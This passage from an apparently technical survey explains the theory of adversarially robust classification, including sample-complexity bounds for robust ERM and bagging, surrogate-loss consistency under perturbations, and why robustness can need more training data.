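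In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) credits Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour with a matching sample size for robust ERM, of order d·log(k)/ε up to smaller logarithmic factors. Their earlier bound grew like k·log k. Montasser and colleagues had noted in 2019 that proper learners sometimes need a factor of log k. In the construction with 3m inputs, each perturbation set must contain C(3m − 1, m − 1) private errors, which grows roughly like 6.75^m. A million perturbations are enough for m = 8 but not for m = 9.

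The logarithm of the number of perturbations can still be large. If an adversary can change each of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 steps in either direction, the image has up to 17^3072 perturbations. The natural logarithm of this number is about 8,700, so the bound is finite but thousands of times larger than without an adversary.

### Classes for which robust ERM works

Robust ERM can also work with infinite perturbation sets if the class has a suitable structure. For a threshold on sensor readings, the adversary's best move is always to lower a reading labelled 1 by r or raise a reading labelled 0 by r, so robust ERM is ordinary ERM on shifted data. The robust loss has dimension 1, and if some threshold has zero robust risk, 106 examples are again enough for a robust risk of at most 5 percent with 99 percent confidence.

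Linear classifiers in n dimensions are almost as simple. Suppose the score is w·x + b, the label y is +1 or −1, and the adversary can move x by a Euclidean distance of up to r. The lowest value of y(w·x + b) that the adversary can reach is

w·(yx) + b·y − r‖w‖.

This is a linear function of the n + 2 numbers yx, y and 1, so the robust loss has dimension at most n + 2, while the classifiers have dimension n + 1.

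The robust loss can even be much simpler than the class. Montasser and colleagues consider the class of all predictors on an infinite domain, with an adversary who can replace any input by any other. Every predictor that uses both labels has a robust loss of 1 on every example, so the learner only needs to choose between the two constant predictors. If one of them has zero robust risk, the learner can identify it from a single example, even though the class has infinite VC dimension.

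The 2019 paper leaves open whether any interesting class of neural networks needs an improper learner. Adversarially trained networks often have a low robust training error but a much higher robust risk, and Montasser sees the impossibility theorem as the theoretical counterpart of this overfitting. The theorem shows that a simple class can overfit this way at any sample size, but not that real networks overfit for the same reason. For that, their errors would have to be arranged like the private errors in the construction, and the theorem gives no evidence that they are.

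### Replacing the 0-1 loss

Robust ERM minimizes the number of errors, which gradient descent can't do because a small change in the weights usually leaves that number unchanged. Training therefore uses a *surrogate loss* φ(y·f(x)), where f is the score, y is +1 or −1, and φ is a continuous function that never increases and tends to zero. Common choices are the *hinge loss* max(1 − t, 0) and the *logistic loss* ln(1 + e^(−t)). Both are convex, which makes them easier to minimize. Adversarial training minimizes the *robust surrogate risk*, which is the expected value of the largest φ(y·f(x′)) over x′ in U(x).

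A surrogate loss is *consistent for accuracy* if, on every distribution, every sequence of score functions whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum also has standard risk approaching its minimum. It is *consistent for robustness* if the same holds for robust surrogate risk and robust risk. These are properties of a loss, not of a learning rule. They concern exact risks, as if data were unlimited, and allow every possible score function, so they don't address the problem of private errors.

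Bartlett and colleagues showed in 2006 that a convex loss is consistent for accuracy exactly when it has a negative slope at zero, as the hinge and logistic losses do. But Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) that no convex loss is consistent for robustness.

### The simplest failing distribution

Suppose every input is 0, half of the labels are plus and half are minus, and the adversary's radius is 0.1. A score above zero predicts plus, and any other score predicts minus. No predictor can have a robust risk below 1/2, and any constant score attains this value.

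Let f_n be −1/n at the input 0 and 1/n everywhere else. The adversary leaves the input at 0 when the label is plus and moves it slightly when the label is minus. Both choices cause an error, so the robust risk of f_n is 1 for every n. The largest loss is φ(−1/n) for either label, so the robust surrogate risk is φ(−1/n), which tends to φ(0) as n grows.

For a convex loss, φ(0) is the lowest possible value. The surrogate risk of any score function is at least the average of φ(α) and φ(−α), where α is its score at 0, and convexity makes this average at least φ(0). The scores f_n therefore approach the minimum of the robust surrogate risk while their robust risk stays at its maximum. With the logistic loss, the values are:

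| Score | Robust surrogate risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| f_10 | 0.744 | 1 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.724 | 0.5 |
| f_100 | 0.698 | 1 |
| f_1000 | 0.694 | 1 |
| Constant 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |

Given a choice between f_100 and the constant 0.5, training would choose f_100, which has twice the robust risk. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) notes that a lower surrogate risk need not mean a lower error, even when the loss is consistent. But with a consistent loss, the error must approach its best value as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum, and here the error does not.

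The example also works when the data don't all lie at one point. If inputs are uniform on [−0.1, 0.1] with coin-toss labels, an adversary with radius 0.1 can move any input to 0 or away from 0, so f_n has the same two risks.

A convex loss fails here because its best score is zero, the decision threshold, when both labels are equally likely. Without an adversary, the score can fall on either side of zero, since either prediction is right half of the time. With an adversary, all the scores in a perturbation set must be on the same side, but tiny scores on both sides barely increase the surrogate loss. The Chebyshev scores had a similar weakness because they also approached zero while crossing it.

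*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) had already ruled out convex losses for linear models, using a pointwise version of consistency called *calibration*. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) extended this to generalized linear models and one-layer networks. Meunier and colleagues object that these papers count a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels. Under that convention, the constant function 0 would have a risk of 1 in the one-point example even without an adversary, so convex losses would fail for a reason unrelated to attacks. The proof by Meunier and colleagues avoids this problem because f_n is never zero.

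### Which losses are consistent for robustness?

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found the exact condition. A loss is consistent for robustness if and only if some score does better than zero on a coin-toss label, or in symbols

inf over α of ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) < φ(0).

The one-point example shows that the condition is necessary, and their theorem shows that nothing else can go wrong. All the losses in this table are consistent for accuracy:

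| Loss φ(t) | φ(0) | Lowest average on a coin-toss label | Consistent for robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, max(1 − t, 0) | 1 | 1 | No |
| Logistic, ln(1 + e^(−t)) | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^t) | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Shifted sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(t−1)) | 0.731 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Margin loss, min(1, max(1 − t, 0)) | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

A loss can be nonconvex and still fail, as the sigmoid does. When the label is a coin toss, the sigmoid's average loss is 0.5 at every score, so a score of zero is as good as any other. Shifting the sigmoid to the right makes zero a bad score, and Meunier and colleagues had conjectured that such shifted losses would work.

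The proof considers the adversary's best attack, which turns the data into a new distribution of perturbed inputs. Scores that approach the minimum robust surrogate risk must also approach the minimum ordinary surrogate risk on this new distribution. If the condition holds, every optimal score is at least some fixed distance from zero, whatever the probability of a plus label. The scores therefore stay away from zero at nearly all perturbed inputs, so a tiny change can no longer reverse a prediction.

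For the margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed also prove that if training brings the robust surrogate risk within some amount, such as 0.01, of its lowest possible value, the robust risk is within the same amount of its own lowest possible value. This holds because the margin loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss and the two have the same best robust value.

However, the margin loss is harder to minimize. It equals 1 for every score on the wrong side of zero, so its gradient doesn't indicate how to correct a misclassified example.

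### When a convex loss is good enough

Convex losses cause no such problem when the best possible robust risk is zero, as it is on r-separated data. Meunier and colleagues prove this for every loss that is consistent for accuracy. A short calculation also bounds the robust risk. If some perturbation of an example causes an error, the largest loss over that example's perturbations is at least φ(0), so the robust risk is at most the robust surrogate risk divided by φ(0). With the logistic loss, a robust surrogate risk of 0.01 guarantees a robust risk of at most about 1.4 percent. So the choice of a convex loss can't explain why a network remains fragile on separated data once its robust surrogate risk is small.

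When the classes overlap, the outcome depends on the distribution. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) proves that, for data with a density, a convex loss consistent for accuracy is also consistent for robustness on a given distribution if and only if the best robust classifier is essentially unique. Two best classifiers count as the same if every classifier that agrees with both wherever they agree is also a best one. Uniqueness in this sense is equivalent to the inputs where both labels are equally likely having probability zero after some optimal attack.

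Suppose the two labels are equally common and the inputs with each label follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 for minus and at 2 for plus. An adversary with radius 0.5 moves the centres to 0.5 and 1.5. The labels are then equally likely only at the midpoint, which has probability zero, so convex losses work. The best cutoff is 1, with a robust risk of 31 percent. An adversary with radius 1 can move both centres to 1, which makes the labels equally likely at every input. The classifier that always predicts plus and the one that always predicts minus are then both optimal, with a robust risk of 50 percent. Some classifiers between them are worse, so uniqueness fails, and so do convex losses.

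In this example, a convex loss fails only when the adversary is so strong that no classifier does better than random guessing, but this is not true in general. Frank cites a distribution on which the best robust classifier is not unique at any positive radius, although the most accurate classifier is unique. For two Gaussians with the same centre and different spreads, however, the best robust classifier is unique at every radius. It is not known which well-behaved distributions guarantee uniqueness at small radii.

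Consistency alone doesn't limit how slowly the robust risk approaches its best value. Frank (2025) gives such limits in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*. For a loss that is consistent for robustness, the excess robust risk is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk, whatever the distribution. The constant, about 4.3 for the shifted sigmoid, is 1 divided by the gap between the two numeric columns of the table above.

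A convex loss can have a bound of the same form if an optimal attack leaves every label sufficiently predictable. For instance, if the probability of a plus label after the attack is never strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, the constant is 5 for the hinge loss and about 50 for the logistic loss. Without this assumption, Frank proves a bound that depends on the distribution and applies whenever the loss is consistent for robustness on that distribution. It is unknown whether these bounds are the best possible.

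All of these positive results let the learner choose any score function. If the learner must choose from a restricted class, minimizing a convex loss can produce a poor classifier even without an adversary. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* cites a 2012 result that the score function with the lowest convex surrogate risk in a class can misclassify almost every input while another function in the class misclassifies almost none.

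## Can every learnable class be learned robustly, and with how many examples?

Every PAC learnable class of binary classifiers is also robustly PAC learnable, for any choice of perturbation sets. In the worst case, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. The learner must be allowed to return a predictor from outside the class, because for some classes every proper learner fails. Similarly, if a class is nonuniformly learnable and the learner is given the perturbation sets, some rule learns the class nonuniformly with a guarantee on robust risk.

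### The 2019 theorem and its exponential bound

In the paper that proved proper learners can fail, Montasser and colleagues also gave an improper learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension d. It runs robust ERM on every subset of the training data of a fixed size of order d. It then applies *boosting*, which repeatedly shifts weight towards the points that the hypotheses chosen so far get wrong. The resulting majority vote is correct on every perturbation of every training example.

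This vote has a low robust risk because it fits every perturbation and a small part of the data determines it. Fitting alone wouldn't guarantee a low robust risk. If a few of the m training examples are enough to reconstruct a predictor, the others work almost like a fresh test set. Learning theorists call this argument *sample compression*.

The number of voters depends on the *dual VC dimension* d*, which swaps the roles of inputs and hypotheses. It is the largest number of hypotheses whose predictions take every possible combination as the input varies. For two thresholds a < b, no input makes h_a output 0 and h_b output 1, so thresholds have d* = 1. For linear classifiers, d* is of the same order as d. For any class, d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1, and some classes reach this bound.

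The vote needs on the order of d* hypotheses, each trained on the order of d examples, so about d·d* examples determine it. In the realizable case, d·d*/ε examples are therefore enough, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10, d* can reach 2,047, which makes the bound about 2,000 times the ordinary d/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The learner is also slow because the number of calls it makes to robust ERM grows like m^d.

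### Which classes are robustly learnable at all?

A finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) gives the example of linear classifiers on inputs with infinitely many features, where an adversary can change all but d of the features at will. These classifiers have infinite VC dimension, but on the order of d examples are enough for a learner that ignores the features the adversary controls.

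The exact condition comes from a graph built from the class and the perturbation sets. Each node is a dataset of n labelled examples that some hypothesis fits on every perturbation. An edge joins two datasets that differ in a single example, if the two differing examples have opposite labels and share a perturbation z. If a learner has seen only the n − 1 common examples and must label z, either dataset could be the true one, so any prediction is wrong for one of them. Choosing a learner therefore means directing every edge towards the dataset whose label the learner predicts.

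A *leave-one-out mistake* is an example on which an adversary can fool the learner after it has trained on the rest of the dataset. In the graph, these are the examples with an outgoing edge. The best learner directs the edges so that no dataset has many leave-one-out mistakes. With 2n − 1 examples, its worst-case expected robust risk is at most four times the lowest that any learner can achieve with n examples.

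The graph also defines a dimension D, the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has the property that every way of directing its edges gives some dataset at least n/3 leave-one-out mistakes. A class is robustly learnable if and only if D is finite, and the number of examples it needs is of order D/ε, up to logarithmic factors. However, D is hard to calculate. The best general upper bound on D in 2022 was of order d·d*, again up to logarithmic factors, and Montasser and colleagues conjectured that D is at most a constant times d.

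They also found a limitation of *local* learners, which have access to the perturbation sets only at their training inputs. Adversarial training is local. Suppose the domain consists of triples of points. In each triple, every hypothesis labels the first point plus and the second minus, but hypotheses can label the third either way. The adversary can reach the third point from exactly one of the other two. A learner with access to all the perturbation sets needs no data, because it can give the third point the label of the point from which the adversary can reach it.

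Suppose the data are uniform over the plus and minus points of 3m triples. A sample of m examples misses at least two thirds of the triples, and a local learner has to guess on those. Half of these guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess leaves one of the triple's two data points open to attack. The expected robust risk is therefore at least 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6. This class has infinite VC dimension. Such a failure cannot occur when the VC dimension is finite, because the learners in the 2026 theorems are local.

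### Bounds that match ordinary learning

In August 2026, Montasser proved that a number of examples linear in d is enough. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same bound for the realizable case with a different algorithm, and also found the best rate for the agnostic case. Their improper learner guarantees, for every distribution and with probability at least 1 − δ, a robust risk of at most

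R* + C · ( √( R* · (d + ln(1/δ)) / m ) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / m ),

where R* is the lowest robust risk in the class. The constant C does not depend on the class, the distribution or the perturbation sets. In the realizable case R* is zero, so only the last term remains. The numbers of examples that are enough to come within ε of R* are:

| Setting | Examples, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Realizable | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε |
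| Agnostic | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² |

No learner can reduce these sample sizes by more than a constant factor for all perturbation sets, because ordinary learning, the special case in which U(x) contains only x, already needs this many examples. But this compares worst cases over all distributions, so robust learning can still require more data on a particular task.

The bound also no longer depends on the number of perturbations. For an adversary who can change each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 steps, the bound for robust ERM contains a factor of about 8,700 that is absent here. Earlier work achieved a nearly linear dependence on d only by relaxing the benchmark, comparing the learner with hypotheses whose robust error was measured at a slightly larger radius than the adversary's.

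AI systems contributed to both papers. Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main technical ideas came from an iterative process with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5. Montasser used ChatGPT Pro and Codex to help develop several of the ideas and proofs.

### Binomial bagging

*Bagging*, which Breiman introduced in 1996, trains many predictors on random parts of the data and lets them vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri use a version that they call *binomial bagging*:

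1. For every subset of the m training examples, including the empty one, run robust ERM on that subset.
2. At any input, calculate the share of the resulting 2^m hypotheses that output plus.
3. Predict plus if this share is at least one half, and minus otherwise.

A random subset contains each example with probability one half, independently of the others, so its size has a binomial distribution.

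The class on which proper learners fail shows why the vote is robust even when each hypothesis in it is not. Every true label is plus, and each hypothesis outputs minus only at points where no other hypothesis does. For some choice of the data, any proper learner with m examples has an expected robust risk of at least 25 percent.

Suppose binomial bagging makes a leave-one-out mistake on an example i, because the vote over subsets of the other examples is wrong at some perturbation z_i. Only one hypothesis h outputs minus at z_i, so robust ERM must have returned h for more than half of the subsets that omit i, which is more than a quarter of all subsets. The same h can't also cause a mistake on another example j, because robust ERM would then return h only for subsets that omit both i and j, and these make up exactly a quarter. Each mistake therefore has its own hypothesis, returned for more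 than a quarter of all subsets, so there can be at most three mistakes.

Any one of n + 1 independent examples could equally well have been the test example, so the expected robust risk after n examples equals the expected share of leave-one-out mistakes among the n + 1. With 1,000 examples, binomial bagging has an expected robust risk of at most 3/1001, or about 0.3 percent, on the same data where a proper learner can't get below 25 percent.

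An adversary who faces a single hypothesis can choose a perturbation that suits that hypothesis. Against a vote, the adversary needs one perturbation that fools at least half of the voters. Montasser expresses this as a change in the order of two operations. Let f_S be the hypothesis that robust ERM returns on a random sample S of n examples. A single hypothesis has the expected robust risk

average over (x, y) and S of [ max over z in U(x) of 1{f_S(z) ≠ y} ],

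which need not fall as n grows. For the vote, the relevant quantity is

average over (x, y) of [ max over z in U(x) of the probability over S that f_S(z) ≠ y ],

which is of order d/n up to a logarithmic factor. The worst z for x now depends on the distribution of samples and not on any one sample. One can therefore fix a worst z for each x in advance, and what remains is ordinary learning on the shifted inputs, where any rule that fits the sample succeeds.

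### Why there are at most 60d leave-one-out mistakes

In a general class, many hypotheses can err at the same point, so Hanneke and Shaeiri replace the argument about private errors with two counting steps. They take any sample of m examples that some hypothesis fits on every perturbation, and let q be the number of leave-one-out mistakes. For each mistake i, they fix one perturbation z_i at which the vote determined by the other examples is wrong.

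Fixing these *witnesses* lets us use the VC dimension, because then only the labels at q particular points matter, rather than the labels at every point of the perturbation sets.

**Many subsets produce many errors.** Half of all subsets omit example i, and for at least half of those, robust ERM returns a hypothesis that is wrong at z_i, so at least a quarter of all subsets lead to an error at z_i. This holds for each of the q witnesses, so the average subset leads to at least q/4 errors. No subset leads to more than q errors, so at least one sixteenth of the subsets must lead to q/5 or more. Otherwise the average would be below q/16 + (15/16)·(q/5) = q/4.

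**No large pattern of errors can be common.** By *Sauer's lemma*, a class of VC dimension d can label q ≥ d points in at most (eq/d)^d ways, where e is about 2.718. The subsets with at least q/5 errors therefore produce at most this many patterns of right and wrong answers at the witnesses. By the pigeonhole principle, at least one of these patterns comes from at least 1/(16·(eq/d)^d) of all subsets.

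But a subset that contains example i never leads to an error at z_i, because robust ERM fits every perturbation of the examples it receives. All subsets with the same pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples. At most a share 2^(−q/5) of all subsets do so. Comparing the two shares gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, so the inequality fails when q is large enough. For d = 1, it fails at q = 60, where the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610. For every d, it fails once q reaches 60d, so binomial bagging makes at most 60d leave-one-out mistakes, however large the sample.

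For d = 10, this means at most 600 mistakes. With 60,000 examples, the expected robust risk is about 600/60,000, or 1 percent. The constant 60 is larger than necessary for d = 10 because it must also work for d = 1. For d = 10, the inequality fails at q = 350, so the same proof shows that 35,000 examples are enough.

The bound on leave-one-out mistakes also proves the 2022 conjecture. If we direct the edges of the graph according to the predictions of binomial bagging, no dataset has more than 60d mistakes. A dataset size n can count towards D only if n/3 is at most 60d, so D is at most 180d. Montasser proved the conjecture with a similar leave-one-out bound for a different kind of bagging. A related conjecture, which would replace D with a simpler dimension that doesn't involve directing edges, is still open.

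A rule with an expected risk of 1 percent can still do badly on an occasional sample. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri train a vote on the first t examples for every t from m/4 to m − 1, then take a majority of these votes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average robust risk of the votes is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/m. Wherever the final majority is wrong, at least half of the votes are wrong at the same perturbation, so the majority's robust risk is at most twice the average.

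### The agnostic case needs a learned threshold

If no hypothesis in the class is fully robust, a majority vote may have up to about twice the robust risk of the best hypothesis, R*. The labels are 0 and 1, and the *score* of an input is the share of voters that output 1. The loss on an example is the largest gap between score and label over its perturbations. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that the total leave-one-out loss is at most the number of robust errors of the best hypothesis, plus a term of order √(dm). Averaged over the sample, this bound approaches R* as the sample grows. But a majority vote can err on every example whose loss is one half, so the argument only bounds its robust risk by about 2R*.

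Learning the cutoff for the score, instead of fixing it at one half, solves this problem. A cutoff drawn uniformly at random from [0, 1] makes a robust error on an example with probability equal to the gap. The robust risk averaged over all cutoffs therefore equals the average gap, and the best cutoff has at most this risk. The learner averages the scores of votes trained on between one third and two thirds of the data, then picks the cutoff with the fewest robust errors on the last third. Choosing one cutoff is as easy as learning a threshold, so this step adds little to the error.

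Montasser's agnostic learner instead uses a 2019 reduction. It finds the largest part of the sample that some hypothesis labels correctly under every perturbation, then runs boosting on that part. The bound on its excess robust risk has an additional logarithmic factor, with d·ln²(m) in place of d.

### How many calls to robust ERM are necessary?

Exact binomial bagging trains 2^m hypotheses, which is infeasible for all but the smallest samples. A random selection of these hypotheses can vote instead if it accurately estimates the full vote shares at every input, including every perturbation. Ensuring this is a uniform convergence problem in which the hypotheses are the data and the inputs act as the class, so it takes on the order of d* voters. The exponential quantity from the 2019 bound therefore still affects the amount of computation, but no longer the number of examples.

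Montasser's algorithm needs on the order of d* + ln(1/δ) calls. Each call receives a *bootstrap sample*, drawn with replacement from the first t examples for a random t. The calls don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel, whereas the boosting in the 2019 learner has to run in sequence.

Montasser also proves that some classes require this many calls. For every d and every sample size, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes at most d* − 1 calls can fail, meaning that with probability at least 1/3 its robust risk exceeds 1/5, although some hypothesis in the class has robust risk zero. These hard classes depend on the sample size. The result holds however the learner combines the returned hypotheses, provided it has no other access to the class.

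The case d = 1, where d* = 3, illustrates the reason. Suppose the learner makes two calls. The class is so large that neither call is likely to return the robust hypothesis, which is the target. Montasser's construction then contains two points u and v with these labels:

| Hypothesis | Label at u | Label at v |
|---|---|---|
| One returned hypothesis | minus | minus |
| The other returned hypothesis | plus | plus |
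| The target and all others | plus | minus |

The adversary can move a test input with label plus to u and one with label minus to v. Each returned hypothesis gives u and v the same label, so the learner can't tell which point should be plus. If it gives both points the same label, it is wrong for one of the two test labels. If it gives them different labels, it has an even chance of getting them the wrong way round. Either way, it errs half of the time. More data doesn't help, because the class contains many such pairs and the sample carries no information about most of them. The argument does not extend to three calls, because at most two hypotheses in this class give the same label to two points when the adversary can move only plus inputs to one and only minus inputs to the other.

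So 2,046 calls can be too few when d = 10. Ordinary PAC learning needs far fewer, since a majority vote of three hypotheses, each from an independent call to ERM, achieves the optimal rate. For linear classifiers, d* is about as small as d, so robust learning also needs few calls.

A learner can be proper, meaning that its final predictor belongs to the class, if the class contains good substitutes for majority votes. Let k be the smallest number, at least 2, such that for any finite collection of hypotheses, some member of the class agrees with their majority vote wherever the minority is less than a fraction 1/k of the collection. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a proper learner then succeeds with order (k·d·ln(k) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable case. The majority vote of an odd number of thresholds is itself a threshold, at the median cutoff. In the class with private errors, the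 majority vote of many hypotheses is plus everywhere, but no member of the class is plus everywhere. Combining the constructions for all sample sizes gives a class with infinite k.

Adversarial training of neural networks only approximates robust ERM. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting among adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting.

### Robust learners for nonuniformly learnable classes

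The agnostic theorem also has a consequence for nonuniform learning, derived below, that Hanneke and Shaeiri do not state.

By Benedek and Itai's theorem, a nonuniformly learnable class of binary classifiers is a countable union of classes H_1, H_2 and so on, each with a finite VC dimension d_n. Structural risk minimization can't simply use robust training error here, because its penalty would have to depend on the VC dimension of the robust losses, which may be infinite. The following rule avoids the problem by testing only one predictor for each H_n:

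1. Split the sample into a training part and a held-out part, with v examples in the held-out part.
2. For each n, run the agnostic robust learner for H_n on the training part, and call the result f_n.
3. Return the f_n with the smallest sum of robust error on the held-out part and penalty p(n), where

p(n) = √( (n·ln 2 + ln(4/δ)) / (2v) ).

The penalty grows without limit as n grows, while the held-out error is at most 1. The rule can therefore select only finitely many values of n, so it needs to train only finitely many predictors. It also needs access to the perturbation sets of the inputs in its sample.

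Let h be any comparison hypothesis, and let n be an index for which H_n contains h. The held-out examples are not used in training, so we can treat each f_k as fixed when applying Hoeffding's inequality to them. The inequality shows that the held-out robust error of f_k differs from its robust risk by more than p(k) with probability at most 2^(−k)·δ/2. These probabilities sum to at most δ/2 over all k, so with probability at least 1 − δ/2 the difference is at most p(k) for every k. In that case, the argument for structural risk minimization applies, and the robust risk of the returned predictor is at most that of f_n plus 2p(n).

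The agnostic theorem bounds the remaining term. With t training examples and probability at least 1 − δ/2, the robust risk of f_n exceeds that of h by at most a constant times √((d_n + ln(2/δ))/t), provided t is at least d_n + ln(2/δ). Altogether, with probability at least 1 − δ,

robust risk of the output ≤ robust risk of h + C′·√((d_n + ln(2/δ))/t) + 2p(n),

where C′ is a universal constant. Both extra terms shrink to zero at a speed that depends on h, through n and d_n, but not on the distribution. This is the nonuniform guarantee with robust risk in place of standard risk. Every nonuniformly learnable class of binary classifiers therefore has a robust nonuniform learner, subject to the technical measurability conditions of the agnostic theorem.

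The penalty for not knowing the right index is small. With 10,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, 2p(n) is about 0.03 for n = 1 and 0.05 for n = 10. With a million held-out examples, both values are ten times smaller.

The class of polynomial classifiers on the real line is a union of this kind, so it has a robust nonuniform learner. On the two-point task where the Chebyshev rule stays fully vulnerable, the new rule's robust risk tends to 0 because the class contains the line 2x − 1.

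The guarantee ensures low robust risk only if some hypothesis in the class has low robust risk. If the class contains only the grid classifier, a rule meets the guarantee by returning that classifier, however vulnerable it is.

The converse of the result is false, because a strong adversary can make learning easier. The class of all predictors on an infinite domain is not nonuniformly learnable, but it is robustly PAC learnable against an adversary that can replace any input with any other.

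## Why does robustness cost extra data in some simple tasks?

In the worst case, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, but it can need many more on a particular task. For some tasks, one example is enough for high accuracy, but robustness on the same data requires a number of examples that grows with the dimension. Robust learning can need even more examples if the predictor has to match the true label at every perturbed point, because the training examples may not reveal those labels.

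### Two overlapping Gaussians

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task in which inputs have n coordinates and the two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally likely. An input with label y is yθ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, where θ is an unknown vector of Euclidean length about √n. The adversary can change every coordinate by up to r, and error is measured using the corrupted-instance definition.

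One example (x, y) gives a simple rule, which predicts the sign of a new input's inner product with yx. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this rule very probably has a standard risk of at most 1 percent if σ is at most a small constant times n^(1/4). Suppose n = 10,000, σ = 6, and the coordinates of θ have typical size 1. The noise in each coordinate is about six times as large as the signal, but the rule combines the signal from all 10,000 coordinates. The inner product of two plus inputs averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 3,700, so the rule errs on only about 0.3 percent of inputs.

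An adversary that changes each coordinate by 0.5, a twelfth of the noise's standard deviation, can shift the inner product by about 24,000, enough to make the rule wrong on nearly every input. The shift is this large because the adversary can push every coordinate in the harmful direction, whereas random noise partly cancels across coordinates.

Averaging the vectors yx over more examples reduces the noise in the learned weights. For r between n^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging over order r²√n examples brings the robust risk down to 1 percent. They also prove that no learner, linear or not, can do much better than guessing if it has fewer than order r²√n/log n examples. This lower bound is an average over θ, with each coordinate drawn from a standard Gaussian.

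In the proof of the lower bound, the learner's best estimate of θ after m examples is the average of the vectors yx, multiplied by m/(m + σ²). Each coordinate of this estimate typically has size √(m/(m + σ²)), which is only 0.16 after one example with σ = 6. Given these examples, a new plus input follows a Gaussian centred at the estimate, and a new minus input follows one centred at its negative. If no coordinate of the estimate exceeds r in absolute value, the adversary can subtract the estimate from every plus input and add it to every minus input. Both kinds of input then follow the same Gaussian, centred at zero, so no classifier can tell them apart.

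The same perturbation works against every learner trained on that sample, which is another simple case of transfer between models. The perturbation depends only on the label, so the lower bound also holds for an adversary that shifts the two class centres instead of altering individual inputs.

### The cost at 10,000 dimensions

With the constants in the published proof, the lower bound is below one example at this size and so excludes nothing. A small extension of the argument gives the exact answer. Let the adversary move each coordinate of the estimate towards zero by up to r, and let L be the length of the vector that remains. Averaged over θ, the lowest robust risk that any learner can reach from that sample is

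Φ(−L/τ), where τ² = σ² + σ²/(m + σ²).

No classifier can separate the two shifted Gaussians better than this, and a linear classifier that uses the remaining vector as its weights attains it. With σ = 6, the values are approximately:

| Examples | Lowest standard risk | Lowest robust risk at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.008% | 38% |
| 5 | below 0.0001% | 9% |
| 10 | below 0.0001% | 0.3% |

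Robustness therefore takes about ten times as many examples as accuracy, and this ratio grows with the dimension. At 100 million dimensions with σ = 60, one example again gives a standard risk of about 0.3 percent, but reaching the same robust risk takes about 190. The ratio increases 19-fold, less than the 100-fold increase in √n, because with more coordinates the learner can rely on the few whose estimates are too large for the adversary to cancel.

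### A similar task without the extra cost

In the second task of Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate of an input is +1 or −1. The task resembles Nakkiran's, but the learner must discover a hidden pattern θ of +1s and −1s. Coordinate i equals yθ_i with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ now measures how informative a coordinate is.

One example is again enough for accuracy if τ is at least a constant times n^(−1/4). When n = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, two inputs with the same label agree on each coordinate with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so they agree on about 5,200 coordinates, with a standard deviation of about 50. Two inputs with different labels agree on about 4,800. A rule that compares each new input with a single stored example misclassifies about 0.003 percent of inputs.

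As in Nakkiran's task, rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any change of less than 1, so the rule can become robust without more data. But a linear classifier's robust risk is at least 1/6 once the adversary's changes exceed 3τ (0.3 in this example), however much data it is trained on. When τ is of order n^(−1/4), a linear learner needs at least order √n examples, up to logarithmic factors, to be robust to changes of order τ.

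The two tasks are about equally easy without an adversary, so the standard sample size doesn't predict the sample size needed for robustness. In the Gaussian task, a linear classifier is optimal, and no preprocessing can remove the adversary's changes.

### The image experiments of 2018

Schmidt and colleagues wanted to explain a gap they had seen on CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained network correctly classified almost all attacked training images but only 47 percent of attacked test images, which was the best published figure at the time. It correctly classified about 87 percent of unaltered test images. They suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

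In experiments that varied the number of training images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a collection of more than 600,000 images of house numbers), networks on all three datasets needed many more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. On SVHN, as the training set grew, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off well before accuracy on attacked images did.

Based on the binary task, rounding should help on MNIST, because its pixels are mostly close to black or white. Rounding the pixels with a fixed thresholding layer at the start of the network greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness. The same kind of layer made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

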